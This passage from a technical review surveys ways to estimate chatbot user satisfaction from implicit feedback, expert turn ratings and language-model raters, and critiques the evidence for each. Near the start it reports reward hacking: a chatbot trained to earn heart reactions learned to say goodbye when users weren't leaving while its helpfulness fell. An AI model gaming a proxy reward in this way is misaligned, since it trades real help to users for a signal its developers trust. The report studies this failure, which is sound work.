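Recent work on assistants built on large language models often relies on feedback that users give without being asked. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart reactions that users of Meta's chatbot left on about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a model on a million responses, 100,000 of them with hearts, to predict whether a response would get a heart.

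Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in live use. With so few versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even a correlation of 0.80 would make the model useful for predicting which version would get more hearts.

Hearts are an imperfect measure of quality, though. When the researchers trained the chatbot heavily to earn them, the share of messages that received one rose by 28%, from 0.100% to 0.128%, but the chatbot's helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of responses containing "bye" also rose, from 0.7% to 2.8%. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so the chatbot had learned to say goodbye, sometimes when the user wasn't leaving.

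The heart model treats every response without a reaction as a negative example. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, instead estimate two probabilities for each response: y, that the user liked it, and t, that the user would act on liking it, for example by copying the text. The chance of a copy is y · t. If there was no copy, the chance that the user liked the response anyway is

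y(1 − t) / (1 − y · t)

Suppose y is 0.6. If a user doesn't copy a factual answer that satisfied users nearly always copy (t = 0.9), the chance that the user liked it falls to 13%. For small talk that satisfied users rarely copy (t = 0.1), it falls only to 57%. Training alternates between calculating these chances and updating the two models that estimate y and t.

In one test with simulated feedback, this method explained 52% of the variation in the true labels, against 15% when every response without a copy counted as disliked. But users copy 12% of responses whether they like 60% and copy 20% of those, or like 20% and copy 60% of those, so a record of copies alone cannot separate the two cases. The method is guaranteed to be unbiased only if it has correctly separated the probability that a user likes a response from the probability that they copy one they like. A team would need some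 direct ratings to check this.

Users' follow-up messages contain more information than their ratings, but turning them into labels adds errors. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages to chatbots and found that 82% expressed no clear opinion, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. To get more positive examples, they counted engaged follow-up questions as mild approval. They discarded the messages that remained unclear and trained a model on 186,000 examples with four levels of satisfaction. Models trained on the same number of examples from ten times as many users did consistently better, as one would expect if individual habits average out.

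They also corrected 572 labels where a user had complained about a justified refusal. These were only 0.3% of the data, but correcting them raised accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4% on tests where refusing was right, and lowered it from 97.0% to 72.0% on tests where the assistant should have helped. A small group of consistent errors can therefore matter more than a lot of random noise, and correcting them can cause errors in the opposite direction.

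Praise also needs checking because users sometimes praise chatbots for complying with harmful requests, as *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found. The paper also found that when a language model labeled whole conversations for positive, negative or no feedback, its labels matched human labels on only 55% of turns. Peng and colleagues found few errors in small samples using a different language model, so the labeling may have improved, but a team should measure the accuracy on its own conversations.

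### Correcting for who answers

These methods learn only from users who give ratings. If dissatisfied users give ratings more often, cleaner ratings or a better model will not show how satisfied the remaining users were.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, show why ratings alone cannot solve this. A team knows how many users gave a thumbs-up and how many gave a thumbs-down, but it has three unknowns: the true share of satisfied users and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. If U users clicked thumbs-up, D clicked thumbs-down, and dissatisfied users are r times as likely to respond, then

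True share satisfied = U · r / (U · r + D)

In the earlier example, the 35 satisfied and 45 dissatisfied ratings are equally consistent with a true share of satisfied users of 44% (if r is 1), 70% (if r is 3) or 82% (if r is 6).

Morandi and Viswanathan therefore make rough assumptions about how often users leave ratings, and group conversations by topic so that these rates can vary between topics. In a simulation where 62.5% of responses were good, the raw ratings gave an estimate of 26%. Their method gave an estimate of 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. Versions with only weak assumptions about rating rates were off by 22 to 33 percentage points.

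The simulation favored the method, because the method's assumption about satisfied users' response rate was centered on 7%, their true average. When satisfied and dissatisfied users responded equally often, the correction made the estimate worse, raising the error from 2.5 points to 12.5. The authors suggest that teams set the assumptions from their own counts by supposing that about half of users are satisfied. In the example, this gives r = 45 / 35, and the formula then returns exactly 50% because the team had already assumed that figure. A team needs separate evidence about response rates, such as from following up with a random sample of users to get their answers.

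| Method | Error it handles | What it needs | Does it fix who answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement filter | Careless verdicts | A known goal for each dialogue | No |
| Success model from simulated users | Inconsistent verdicts, unfinished test tasks | A realistic simulator | No, it predicts success without ratings |
| Gaussian process with selective questions | Random error, too many questions | Users who answer when asked | No |
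| Pair comparison and cleaning | Random error, ratings that experts dispute | Some expert comparisons | No |
| Real answers, then two models | Missing ratings | Many user answers and annotator labels | Partly, where annotators cover users it never asks |
| Separate models of liking and reacting | Silence that looks like dislike | A way to tell the two apart | Only if it separates them correctly |
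| Labels from follow-up messages | Missing ratings | Accurate labeling of messages | No |
| Response-rate correction | Unequal response rates | Outside evidence about those rates | Only as well as that evidence allows |

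## Combining expert turn ratings with user dialogue ratings

Expert turn ratings show which responses failed, and a user's rating of the whole dialogue indicates how much those failures mattered to that user. For single responses, Park and colleagues combined annotators' labels with users' yes-or-no answers by training a separate model on each and choosing between their predictions. A single estimator can instead use expert turn ratings to help predict the user's dialogue rating.

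### Averaging predicted turn ratings

The simplest method uses two models. The first learns to predict experts' turn ratings. The second predicts the user's overall rating of the dialogue, using the average of the first model's predictions as one input. Because the turn ratings are predicted, the method also works on dialogues that experts haven't rated.

Bodigutla and colleagues tested this in 2019 on their 1,042 end-of-session ratings. Their turn model learned from Response Quality (RQ) labels, and its predictions had a correlation of about 0.79 with the experts' ratings. The second model also received measures such as average speech recognition confidence and the number of times the user interrupted. The researchers tried four types of model, with and without the averaged turn rating, and measured their accuracy at classing dialogues as satisfactory (3 or more) or not:

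| Type of model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Correlation without | Correlation with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso (a linear regression that drops weak predictors) | 73% | 78% | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Decision tree | 64% | 73% | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 67% | 71% | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Gradient boosting (trees that correct each other's errors) | 68% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.60 |

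Adding the extra input raised the best accuracy from 73% (lasso) to 79% (gradient boosting), a difference of about six dialogues in a test set of about 104. The best correlation barely changed. The paper highlights the larger rise for gradient boosting alone, from 68% to 79%.

Still, every model improved on both measures, and gradient boosting relied on the averaged turn rating more than on any other input. The method probably helps, but the test was too small to show how much.

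Averaging turn ratings can hide a serious failure. In an example from the same group's later work, a user orders a cab, hears that the ride will cost $50, and says to cancel it, but the assistant confirms the booking and charges the card. The three turns are rated 5, 5 and 1, which average 3.7, but the whole dialogue is rated 1.

### One network for both labels

That later work, *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020), trained one neural network to predict both expert turn ratings and user dialogue ratings, and let it give some turns more weight than others.

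They collected 3,129 Alexa dialogues with 20,167 turns in 28 domains, such as music, weather and restaurant booking. Users rated each dialogue from 1 to 5 when it ended, and experts gave every turn an RQ rating. About half of the data came from experienced users, a third from users with some experience and 15% from novices. The dialogues came from two systems:

- System A has separate components for understanding requests, choosing actions and wording responses. It supplied 2,133 dialogues, with an average of 5 turns.
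- System B uses a single neural network for all of this. It supplied 996 dialogues, with an average of 9.5 turns.

The 2019 estimator used 48 features, many of them hand-written rules such as a search for "sorry" in the response, which fails on a system that apologizes in different words. The joint model uses 17 features per turn. Two are *sentence embeddings*, one for the request and one for the response. Each is a list of 512 numbers that represents meaning, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar numbers. The other 15 include speech recognition confidence, interruptions, repeated responses, and how closely the user's next request resembles the current one.

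The network makes its predictions in four steps:

1. It processes the turns in both directions, first to last and last to first, and builds up a summary of the dialogue as it goes. This design is called a *BiLSTM*.
2. It predicts an RQ rating for each turn.
3. It calculates a weight for each turn, a technique called *attention*, and takes the weighted average of the predicted ratings: Σ wᵢ · r̂ᵢ, where r̂ᵢ is the predicted rating of turn i and the weights wᵢ add up to 1.
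4. It combines this average with its summary of the whole dialogue to predict the user's rating.

In the cab example, the weighted average would fall below 3 if the last turn had more than half the total weight. The network could also detect the failure from its summary in step 4, without relying on the weights.

### How training balances the two labels

Training reduces both the network's mean squared error on turn ratings, Lₜ, and its mean squared error on dialogue ratings, L_d. Simply adding the two errors together could let the larger one dominate. The researchers also expected users' ratings to be noisier than experts' and wanted noisier labels to count for less.

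They used a method from Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, who developed it for networks that identify objects in an image and estimate their distance at the same time. The network minimizes

Lₜ / (2σₜ²) + L_d / (2σ_d²) + log σₜ + log σ_d

This formula follows from assuming that each rating equals the network's prediction plus a normally distributed error, with variance σₜ² for turns and σ_d² for dialogues. Training fits both variances along with the network's weights. A larger variance gives the corresponding error less weight in the loss, and the log terms keep training from lowering the loss by increasing the variances without limit.

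For a given error L, the best variance is easy to find. The derivative of L / (2σ²) + log σ with respect to σ is

−L / σ³ + 1 / σ

which is zero when σ² = L. Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning*, give this derivation. The best variance is therefore just the mean squared error that the network still makes on that label. With the variances at these values, each label adds ½ + ½ log L to the total, so cutting either error by 10% is worth the same amount.

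The learned variance for dialogue ratings was 1.2 times the variance for turn ratings. The weights are inversely proportional to the variances, so turn errors had 1.2 / 2.2 = 55% of the total weight and dialogue errors had 45%. These weights are nearly equal, so equal weighting would probably have produced similar results, but the researchers didn't test it.

Bodigutla and colleagues interpret the ratio as higher variance in users' ratings. But the error on a label has two parts:

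Error = noise in the ratings + what the network has failed to learn

Suppose the error is 1.0 for turns and 1.2 for dialogues. The 1.2 could consist of 1.0 from noise and 0.2 from imperfect learning, or 0.6 from each, and the ratio between the two errors would be the same. Imperfect learning probably affects dialogue ratings more, because the network had only one dialogue rating for about every six turn ratings.

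Kendall and colleagues describe the variance as uncertainty inherent in the task, which more training data would not remove. Kirchdorfer and colleagues tested this by training a small network on artificial data with a known amount of noise. The learned σ matched the true noise when the pattern in the data was simple, but was too high when the pattern was too complex for the network. With 100 examples, σ was 0.817 whether the data had no noise or a noise level of 0.3. Even with the largest dataset, σ was 0.173 for the noiseless data.

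The correlations for the Alexa data are enough to produce an error ratio of about 1.2. A separate network trained only on turn ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with them, which leaves 1 − 0.76² = 42% of their variation unexplained. The joint model's correlation of 0.70 with users' ratings leaves 51% unexplained. If the two kinds of rating have the same variance, the ratio of the errors is 0.51 / 0.42 = 1.2, whatever caused the errors. The ratio therefore adds little to what the correlations already show about how hard each kind of rating is to predict.

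The learned variances can also be slow to reach their best values. In an image task, Kirchdorfer and colleagues found that the weights took about a quarter of the training time to recover from a poor starting point. The joint model's training stopped early to avoid overfitting, so the 1.2 may partly reflect the variances' starting values.

Even an accurate variance would have limited use for handling bad ratings, because it is the same for every user. A rating from someone who pressed the wrong button counts as much as a careful one. Treating them differently requires a method that examines individual ratings, such as the one Liang and colleagues used to remove suspect scores.

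### What the joint model gained

The researchers tested the estimators on a random 10% of the dialogues. The table gives the correlations between the estimates and users' ratings, with 95% confidence intervals. The estimators for System B alone and for both systems together did not use features that System B could not provide.

| Estimator | System A | Both systems | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with attention, no sentence embeddings | 0.44 ± 0.10 | 0.43 ± 0.08 | 0.38 ± 0.15 |
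| Gradient boosting | 0.59 ± 0.06 | 0.60 ± 0.05 | 0.67 ± 0.10 |
| Gradient boosting with averaged turn rating | 0.66 ± 0.05 | 0.63 ± 0.06 | 0.70 ± 0.09 |
| Network with sentence embeddings | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.66 ± 0.06 | 0.69 ± 0.09 |
| Joint model | 0.69 ± 0.07 | 0.70 ± 0.06 | 0.65 ± 0.10 |

The paper's headline improvement, from 0.43 to 0.70, compares the joint model with the weakest estimator in the table, which had no access to the meaning of the words. A plain network with the same text features as the joint model reached 0.66 without any expert ratings, so most of the improvement does not come from combining the two kinds of ratings.

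The joint model improved on this plain network by 0.04 and on gradient boosting with the averaged turn rating, the best earlier method, by 0.07. The confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons. The differences could still be real, since all the estimators were tested on the same dialogues, but the paper reports no significant advantage over either method. The results for finding dissatisfied users are similar, with F-scores of 0.68 for the joint model, 0.66 for the plain network and 0.63 for the earlier method.

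Expert turn ratings helped about as much through the simple average as through joint training. On System A, the average raised gradient boosting's correlation by 0.07, and joint training raised the network's by the same amount. On both systems together, the gains were 0.03 from the average and 0.04 from joint training. A team that already has a working estimator could reasonably start by adding the average.

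On System B alone, the joint model did worse than the plain network and both versions of gradient boosting. The test had only 96 dialogues, and the researchers consider it inconclusive. The result is still a reason to compare the methods again on a new system, particularly one with longer dialogues and fewer user ratings.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of attention, because every version of the joint model used it. A different form of attention lowered the plain network's correlation on both systems from 0.66 to 0.59, so attention can't be assumed to help.

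### Two example dialogues

The paper shows the weights for two dialogues. In one, a user asks about the film *Hustlers*, then tries to play its soundtrack and find a theater showing it. The assistant describes the plot correctly but gives only part of the cast. It plays a station based on *The Hustler* instead of the soundtrack, keeps playing when the user says "Stop", and then fails to answer whether *Hustlers* is showing. The joint model predicts a rating of 2.5, correctly classifying the user as dissatisfied.

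The researchers point out that the model put more weight on the failed turns, as they had intended. But the 12 weights range only from 0.073 to 0.090, and equal weights would each be 0.083. The weighted average of the predicted turn ratings is 2.54, while the plain average is 2.65. Both are below 3, so the unequal weights weren't needed to get this dialogue right.

Weights this similar would not be enough for the cab example either. If the failed turn had 0.090 / 0.073 = 1.23 times the weight of each successful turn, it would have 38% of the total, and the weighted average of 5, 5 and 1 would be 3.5. The network would have to detect the failure through its summary of the dialogue. Two examples are too few to show how the weights behave in general, but they give little sign that the model had learned to give one disastrous turn more weight than several good ones combined.

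In the other dialogue, which did not come from a real user of the live system, someone tries to book a restaurant:

| Request | Response | Weight | Predicted rating | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the booking app | Greets the user | 0.126 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Book a table at Koreana for two | Not supported | 0.147 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Book the Cheesecake Factory for three | Asks what time | 0.137 | 3.2 | 4 |
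| Three o'clock | Asks what date | 0.135 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Tomorrow | No matching restaurants | 0.152 | 1.1 | 2 |
| OK | No response | 0.153 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Stop | No response | 0.149 | 1.5 | 4 |

The user gave the dialogue 4.0, but the model predicted 2.3. The researchers attribute the difference to a generous user, who was satisfied even though the system offered no other time or restaurant. Their explanation is plausible, since the user never got a table.

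However, the model also predicted ratings that were too low for the last two turns. Silence was an acceptable response to "OK" and "Stop", and the experts gave both turns a 4, but the model predicted 1.0 and 1.5. Replacing those two predictions with the experts' ratings raises the weighted average from 2.4 to 3.2, above the cutoff for a satisfactory dialogue. The average of all seven expert ratings is 3.6, not far below the user's score. The model's turn predictions therefore explain much of the error.

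The model may have learned that silence usually means failure. In the *Hustlers* dialogue, the assistant also didn't respond to the last thing the user said, and the experts rated that turn 2. A team that finds a large gap between predicted and actual user ratings should check the predicted turn ratings before concluding that the user was generous.

### Training on experts' dialogue ratings

Teams without user ratings can have experts rate the whole dialogue as well as each turn. Komma and colleagues trained an estimator on the overall ratings from their Dialog Quality Annotation (DQA) scheme and compared it with four ways of combining turn scores.

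The turn scores came from an existing model, trained on millions of interactions, that estimates how likely a response is to be defective. The new estimator used this model's internal representation of each turn, which is a long list of numbers. For each position in the list, it kept the highest value from any turn, which preserves a strong signal even if it occurs only once. It combined these values with word counts from the dialogue and used a random forest to classify the dialogue as defective (a rating of 1 to 3) or not (4 or 5).

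The researchers trained it on 2,855 dialogues from ten domains and tested it on 714 others. They also tested it on 105 dialogues about shopping products, a domain not in the training data.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F-score | F-score, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average turn score | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Last turn's score | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Defective if either of these is 0.5 or more | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
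| Average with more weight on later turns | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Estimator trained on dialogue ratings | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The trained estimator detected more of the defective dialogues but also produced some false alarms. Its advantage was larger in long dialogues, although only 30 dialogues in the test had seven or more turns.

The package-tracking conversation from the section on annotators shows how averaging can fail. Its three turns have defect scores of 0.05, 0.75 and 0.01. Because the average is 0.27 and the last score is low, none of the four simple methods flags the dialogue, even though the second turn failed. Flagging every dialogue with at least one bad turn would catch it, but would also flag the Giants conversation if its first response got a high defect score. Komma and colleagues didn't include this rule in their comparison.

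Training on dialogue ratings does not fix every error in the turn scores. When a user asks the price of milk and then of organic milk, the turn model gives the first response a defect score of 0.90, apparently because the second question resembles a repeat of a failed request. The turn scores average 0.55, and the trained estimator's score is even higher, at 0.63.

The comparison gives the trained estimator an advantage because the researchers chose its settings to maximize the F-score, while the simple methods used a fixed cutoff of 0.5 and were not trained on the dialogue ratings. Komma and colleagues found that a higher cutoff worked better in some domains and a lower one in others. A simple model that used the average and last turn scores as inputs and was trained on the same dialogue ratings would be a fairer test of how much the rest of the estimator adds.

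The new-domain result is also based on few cases. The reported figures are consistent with a test set with 30 defective dialogues. The trained estimator found 24 of them with 26 false alarms, while the average turn score found 23 with 36 false alarms. Flagging all 105 dialogues would give an F-score of 0.44. The estimator was therefore useful in the new domain, but about half of its warnings were wrong.

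The F-score of 0.81 does not mean that this estimator is better than the joint model, which scored 0.68, because the cutoffs differed and the joint model had the harder task of predicting ratings from users with their own standards, while Komma and colleagues' estimator only had to predict an annotator's ratings. In both studies, ratings of whole dialogues contained information that an average of turn scores did not.

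### Adjusting for generous users

The joint model does not account for differences in how people use the rating scale, which its designers left for future work. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* describes two corrections for an estimator that already has some ratings from each user. These corrections apply to turn ratings but would work the same way for dialogue ratings.

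The first shifts all of a user's predicted ratings by the same amount:

Adjusted rating = predicted rating + average of the user's past ratings − average of the new predictions for that user

Suppose a user's past ratings average 4.2 and the estimator's new predictions for that user average 3.4. The first correction adds 0.8 to every prediction and then rounds it to a whole score. The second correction keeps the predictions' ranking but replaces their values with scores from the user's past ratings. If a user gave a 5 to half of past responses, the top half of that user's new predictions become 5s.

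The second correction, combined with a language model that received a summary of the user's past ratings, achieved an F-score of 0.37 for finding dissatisfying turns. The best method without information about the user scored 0.30. Both scores are low, so a personal scale only partly solves the problem of finding these turns.

Both corrections also assume that the user is about as satisfied now as before. If an update makes the assistant worse and the estimator's predictions fall from 3.4 to 2.4, the first correction adds 1.8 instead of 0.8 and brings the average back to 4.2. A team that wants to track changes in satisfaction should instead calculate how far the user's past ratings were above or below the estimator's predictions for those conversations, and add that fixed difference to new predictions.

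### Turn labels from a single session rating

A team with user ratings but no annotators has the opposite problem of working out which turns led to each rating. Higashinaka and colleagues had limited success with this in 2010. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) gave a language model a transcript and one participant's rating of the conversation, and asked it to assign each of the other speaker's utterances a positive, negative or zero contribution that together added up to the rating. A smaller model then learned to predict these contributions and guided the training of a chatbot. Human evaluators preferred the chatbot's conversation to that of versions trained with earlier methods.

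The data came from 1,656 video conversations between people, averaging 159 turns each. A version that also described the listener's expressions and tone of voice did best on measures of emotional and social quality. The conversations were social, with no task to complete, so the results may not apply to booking or search.

The user's rating determines only the sum of the turns' contributions. If a two-turn session has a rating of 2, the language model could assign 1 to each turn, or 4 to one and −2 to the other. The split depends on how the language model interprets the transcript, and the user's rating can't confirm that the split is right. A team using these labels should have annotators rate a sample of the same turns to check that the low scores went to the responses that actually failed.

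## Using a large language model as the rater

A large language model can follow the same written instructions as a human annotator, so it can rate a conversation without training on ratings. Developers ask the model for a score, have it work out scoring criteria from rated conversations, or fit a small regression to the numbers it computes internally as it processes the text. Papers often describe the result as an estimate of user satisfaction, but many test it only against annotators' ratings.

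### A "user satisfaction" dataset rated by observers

Much of this work uses User Satisfaction Simulation (USS), a dataset that Sun, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021). It contains 6,800 dialogues from five existing collections. Almost half are Chinese customer service chats from online shopping. The rest are in English and include 1,000 each from MultiWOZ and SGD, which cover bookings and information requests, and 1,000 from ReDial, in which people recommend films to each other.

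Despite the name, the USS ratings come from forty hired annotators rather than from users. The annotators read the dialogues and rated each turn and each whole dialogue from 1 to 5, with at least three annotators per dialogue. Their scale is almost identical to Response Quality (RQ), but they rated each response before reading the user's next message. In the Giants conversation, they would not have known that the user meant the baseball team. An estimator that does well on USS agrees with observers, whose agreement with users varies widely between studies.

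The turn ratings also vary little. Of the 12,553 turns from MultiWOZ, 89% have a rating of 3, and only 18 have a 1 or a 5. Later studies often average the annotators' scores and count anything above 3 as satisfied and anything below 3 as dissatisfied, so two 3s and a 4 make a satisfied turn. In one such version of the MultiWOZ data, about 5,700 turns count as satisfied or dissatisfied, although only 1,412 turns in the original have a rating other than 3. At least three-quarters of these labels therefore belong to turns that were originally rated 3 and whose average is only slightly above or below 3.

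Data can be imbalanced in another way when studies label whole dialogues. *CAUSE* points out that satisfied dialogues greatly outnumber dissatisfied ones in the usual tests, so these tests provide little evidence of how well an estimator finds failures. It uses language models to write altered versions of the dialogues with the opposite satisfaction level.

### Asking for a score

The simplest method is to give the model a conversation, a scale and instructions, and ask it for a score. This requires no labels, although a team needs some to check how good the scores are.

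Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, used a DeepSeek reasoning model to rate responses in 378 real coding conversations from 1 to 5. The average was 3.99 for questions about databases and 2.69 for debugging configurations, and it fell as conversations got longer. Human reviewers agreed with the model in over 87% of cases. The reviewers considered the quality of the response and signs such as thanks or the word "don't" in the user's next message, but they didn't have users' own ratings. The agreement therefore shows only that the model and the reviewers drew similar conclusions from the same text, although the study calls the scores "human satisfaction".

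### Criteria learned from rated conversations

Written instructions may not match how the users of a particular product express satisfaction. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, therefore had GPT-4 derive the criteria from conversations that users had rated. Their method, SPUR, has three steps:

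1. **Find reasons.** GPT-4 receives a conversation and its thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and lists up to three ways in which the user showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
2. **Condense them.** GPT-4 summarizes the reasons in batches, adding each summary to the next batch, until it has ten criteria for satisfaction and ten for dissatisfaction.
3. **Score new conversations.** GPT-4 decides whether each criterion applies and, if it does, rates its likely effect on the user's satisfaction from 1 to 10.

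The final score is

Score = Σ (satisfaction ratings) − Σ (dissatisfaction ratings)

and can range from −100 to 100. If a user thanks the assistant (7) and asks an interested follow-up question (4) but also has to correct a mistake (8), the score is 7 + 4 − 8 = 3. A developer can see which criteria produced it, which a single number from a prompt does not show.

Lin and colleagues tested SPUR on conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose assistant, using the users' own thumbs as labels. They also tested it on three of the USS collections, where the labels come from observers. The table gives F-scores averaged over the satisfied and dissatisfied classes in proportion to their size:

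| Method | Copilot (users) | MultiWOZ (observers) | SGD (observers) | ReDial (observers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with instructions only | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 with two rated examples | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked quality criteria | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Linear regression on text embeddings | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| SPUR | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

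SPUR's criteria were more accurate than hand-chosen ones. On Copilot, however, where both methods learned from about 400 rated conversations, SPUR was only slightly better than a linear regression, which needs far less computation. The regression did much worse on the other collections, where it had only about 60 to 80 examples. SPUR is therefore most useful to a team with few ratings. With tens of thousands of ratings, Lin and colleagues got their best results from a regression that used both the embeddings and SPUR's scores.

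The Copilot result is rare evidence that a language model can predict users' own ratings. But it covers only users who clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Some of SPUR's criteria, such as gratitude and negative feedback, also depend on users stating their reaction, so users who left without comment might be harder to judge.

SPUR's criteria also need relearning for each product. When Lin and colleagues replaced the Copilot criteria with ones learned from the target dialogues, the F-score rose by 21% on MultiWOZ and by 9% to 10% on the other two collections. Researchers who reuse the score should check whether its criteria suit their product. For example, *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) uses SPUR to measure satisfaction in a study of how differences in expertise between users and an assistant affect conversations, and cites the original paper for the human validation.

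Copilot had already had more than five billion conversations, and running GPT-4 on every one was too expensive. Lin and colleagues therefore trained small classifiers to reproduce GPT-4's decisions on two criteria, gratitude and negative feedback, and used them in the live product for a week. Users tended to show approval through thumbs ratings and to complain in words, so either source alone would have given a skewed picture.

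A later method, PRAISE, needs no large language model for scoring. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval*, had GPT-4 propose criteria such as "User thanks for solving problem quickly", and had another model write five example messages for each. An embedding model measures how closely a real message resembles the examples, and a logistic regression predicts from these similarities whether the user is satisfied, neutral or dissatisfied. PRAISE keeps the criteria that improve predictions on held-out dialogues, reports which ones worked to GPT-4, and repeats the process up to 50 times.

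With about 800 training dialogues from each of the three collections, PRAISE reached F-scores of 0.57 on MultiWOZ, 0.63 on SGD and 0.64 on ReDial. The best earlier method scored 0.55, 0.63 and 0.60, and GPT-4 with three examples scored 0.43 to 0.45. SPUR scored only 0.32 to 0.42, but it was designed to sort whole conversations into two classes and had to be adapted to sort single turns into three.

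All these labels come from USS, whose annotators had not seen the user's reply when they rated the response. PRAISE, however, applies its criteria to that reply, so a user's "thank you" can help predict the label only when the user's reaction matches what an observer expected. This mismatch, together with the large number of borderline labels, probably limits how well any such method can do on USS. The modest scores may therefore understate how well PRAISE would predict users' own ratings, but testing this would require collecting those ratings.

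### Reading the model's internal states

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called *hidden states*, before it produces any words. *BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Alibaba unrelated to the one that created USS, estimates satisfaction directly from these numbers. This takes much less computation because the model doesn't have to write out a judgment.

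BoRP adds two different endings to the same conversation, one suggesting that the user is satisfied and one that the user is not. It then subtracts the hidden state for the second from that for the first:

v = h(positive ending) − h(negative ending)

Both versions contain the same conversation, so the subtraction should remove most of what reflects the topic and wording. The rest of the method has four steps:

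1. **Find extreme conversations.** Very good and very bad sessions are rare, and BoRP looks for them with the index PI = Z(‖v‖) × ‖v − c‖₁ / μ. Z(‖v‖) is the length of v in standard deviations from its mean, c is the average of all the vectors, and μ is the average distance from c. If v is two standard deviations longer than average and 1.5 times as far from c as usual, PI is 3. If it is two standard deviations shorter, PI is −3. Ordinary sessions score near 0.
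2. **Write a scale.** Another language model compares the extreme sessions and drafts a description of each score from 1 to 5. Staff add rules specific to the product.
3. **Collect expert ratings.** Experts rate 700 sessions using this scale.
4. **Fit the regression.** A *partial least squares* regression finds five combinations of the numbers in v that vary most closely with the experts' ratings, and predicts a score from them. Unusual sessions count for more in training, since otherwise the regression would predict an average score for almost everything.

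The researchers compared BoRP with models that give a score in words. The table shows agreement with the experts on Krippendorff's alpha, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones:

| Method | Agreement with experts | Cost per 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| BoRP with a 14-billion-parameter model | 0.80 | Not reported |
| BoRP with an 8-billion-parameter model | 0.73 | $4 |
| Qwen3-Max, prompted for a score | 0.73 | $124 |
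| Qwen3-14B, prompted for a score | 0.62 | $28 |
| M-Prometheus, a model trained specially as a judge | 0.49 | $34 |

The paper's headline figures of 0.80 and $4 come from different versions of its method, but the cheaper version still matched Qwen3-Max at about a thirtieth of the cost. A team can also switch to a newer language model and refit the regression on the same 700 ratings.

BoRP had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from the experts' ratings and the prompted models did not. Some of the prompted models' errors came from using the scale differently. On a public dataset of rated conversations, Qwen3-Max's wordiness scores had an alpha of only 0.15 but a Pearson correlation of 0.62 with the correct labels. It ranked responses fairly well but scored them too high. BoRP reached 0.70 on both measures. A fairer test would use the same 700 ratings to adjust Qwen3-Max's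 scores, which would probably narrow the gap.

The comparison involves no ratings from users. The experts used a scale that a language model had drafted from conversations selected as extreme using another model's hidden states. The experts agreed very closely (alpha above 0.90), which shows that the scale was easy to apply consistently. But if the models were a poor guide to which conversations are satisfying, the scale could have introduced the same error into the experts' ratings, and BoRP would then have scored well for reproducing it.

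The BoRP team warns that the method may work less well on problems that need step-by-step reasoning and on single-turn conversations with no reaction from the user. Errors were larger when the scores from a middle layer of the model and its last layer differed by more than 1.5 points, so a team using the method could send those sessions to human reviewers.

### Tests against users' own ratings

*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya et al., 2026) tested whether a user's next message reveals dissatisfaction with the last response. It used 107 English conversations with ChatGPT in which users had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. Of 824 user messages, 17.8% followed such a response.

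The study measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision at every level of recall. Random guessing would score about 0.18. GPT-5.1 received only instructions, while BERT-small, a much smaller model, learned from 60% of the messages:

| What the model received | GPT-5.1 | BERT-small |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's response | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| The user's next message | 0.26 | 0.33 |
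| Both | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| The user's previous and next messages | 0.24 | 0.33 |

Both models did better than chance, but neither could reliably identify dissatisfied users. Adding the assistant's response made GPT-5.1 perform worse. In one case, the user changed the subject without being dissatisfied, and the GPT-based models mistook this for a complaint.

BERT-small's advantage may not carry over to new conversations. Messages from one conversation could appear in both the training and test data, so the model could have learned which topics or writing styles went with unhappy users. This would explain why its score hardly depended on which messages it received. The measure may also have put GPT-5.1 at a disadvantage, because the measure rewards ranking messages by how likely they are to show dissatisfaction, and GPT-5.1's yes-or-no answers sort them into only two groups.

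Some reactions were easier to spot from a change in the user's behavior. One user asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop and then replied only "SHORTER". Without learning from any dissatisfaction labels, a method that looked for unusual pairs of consecutive user messages scored 0.33, compared with 0.20 when it was given only the latest message.

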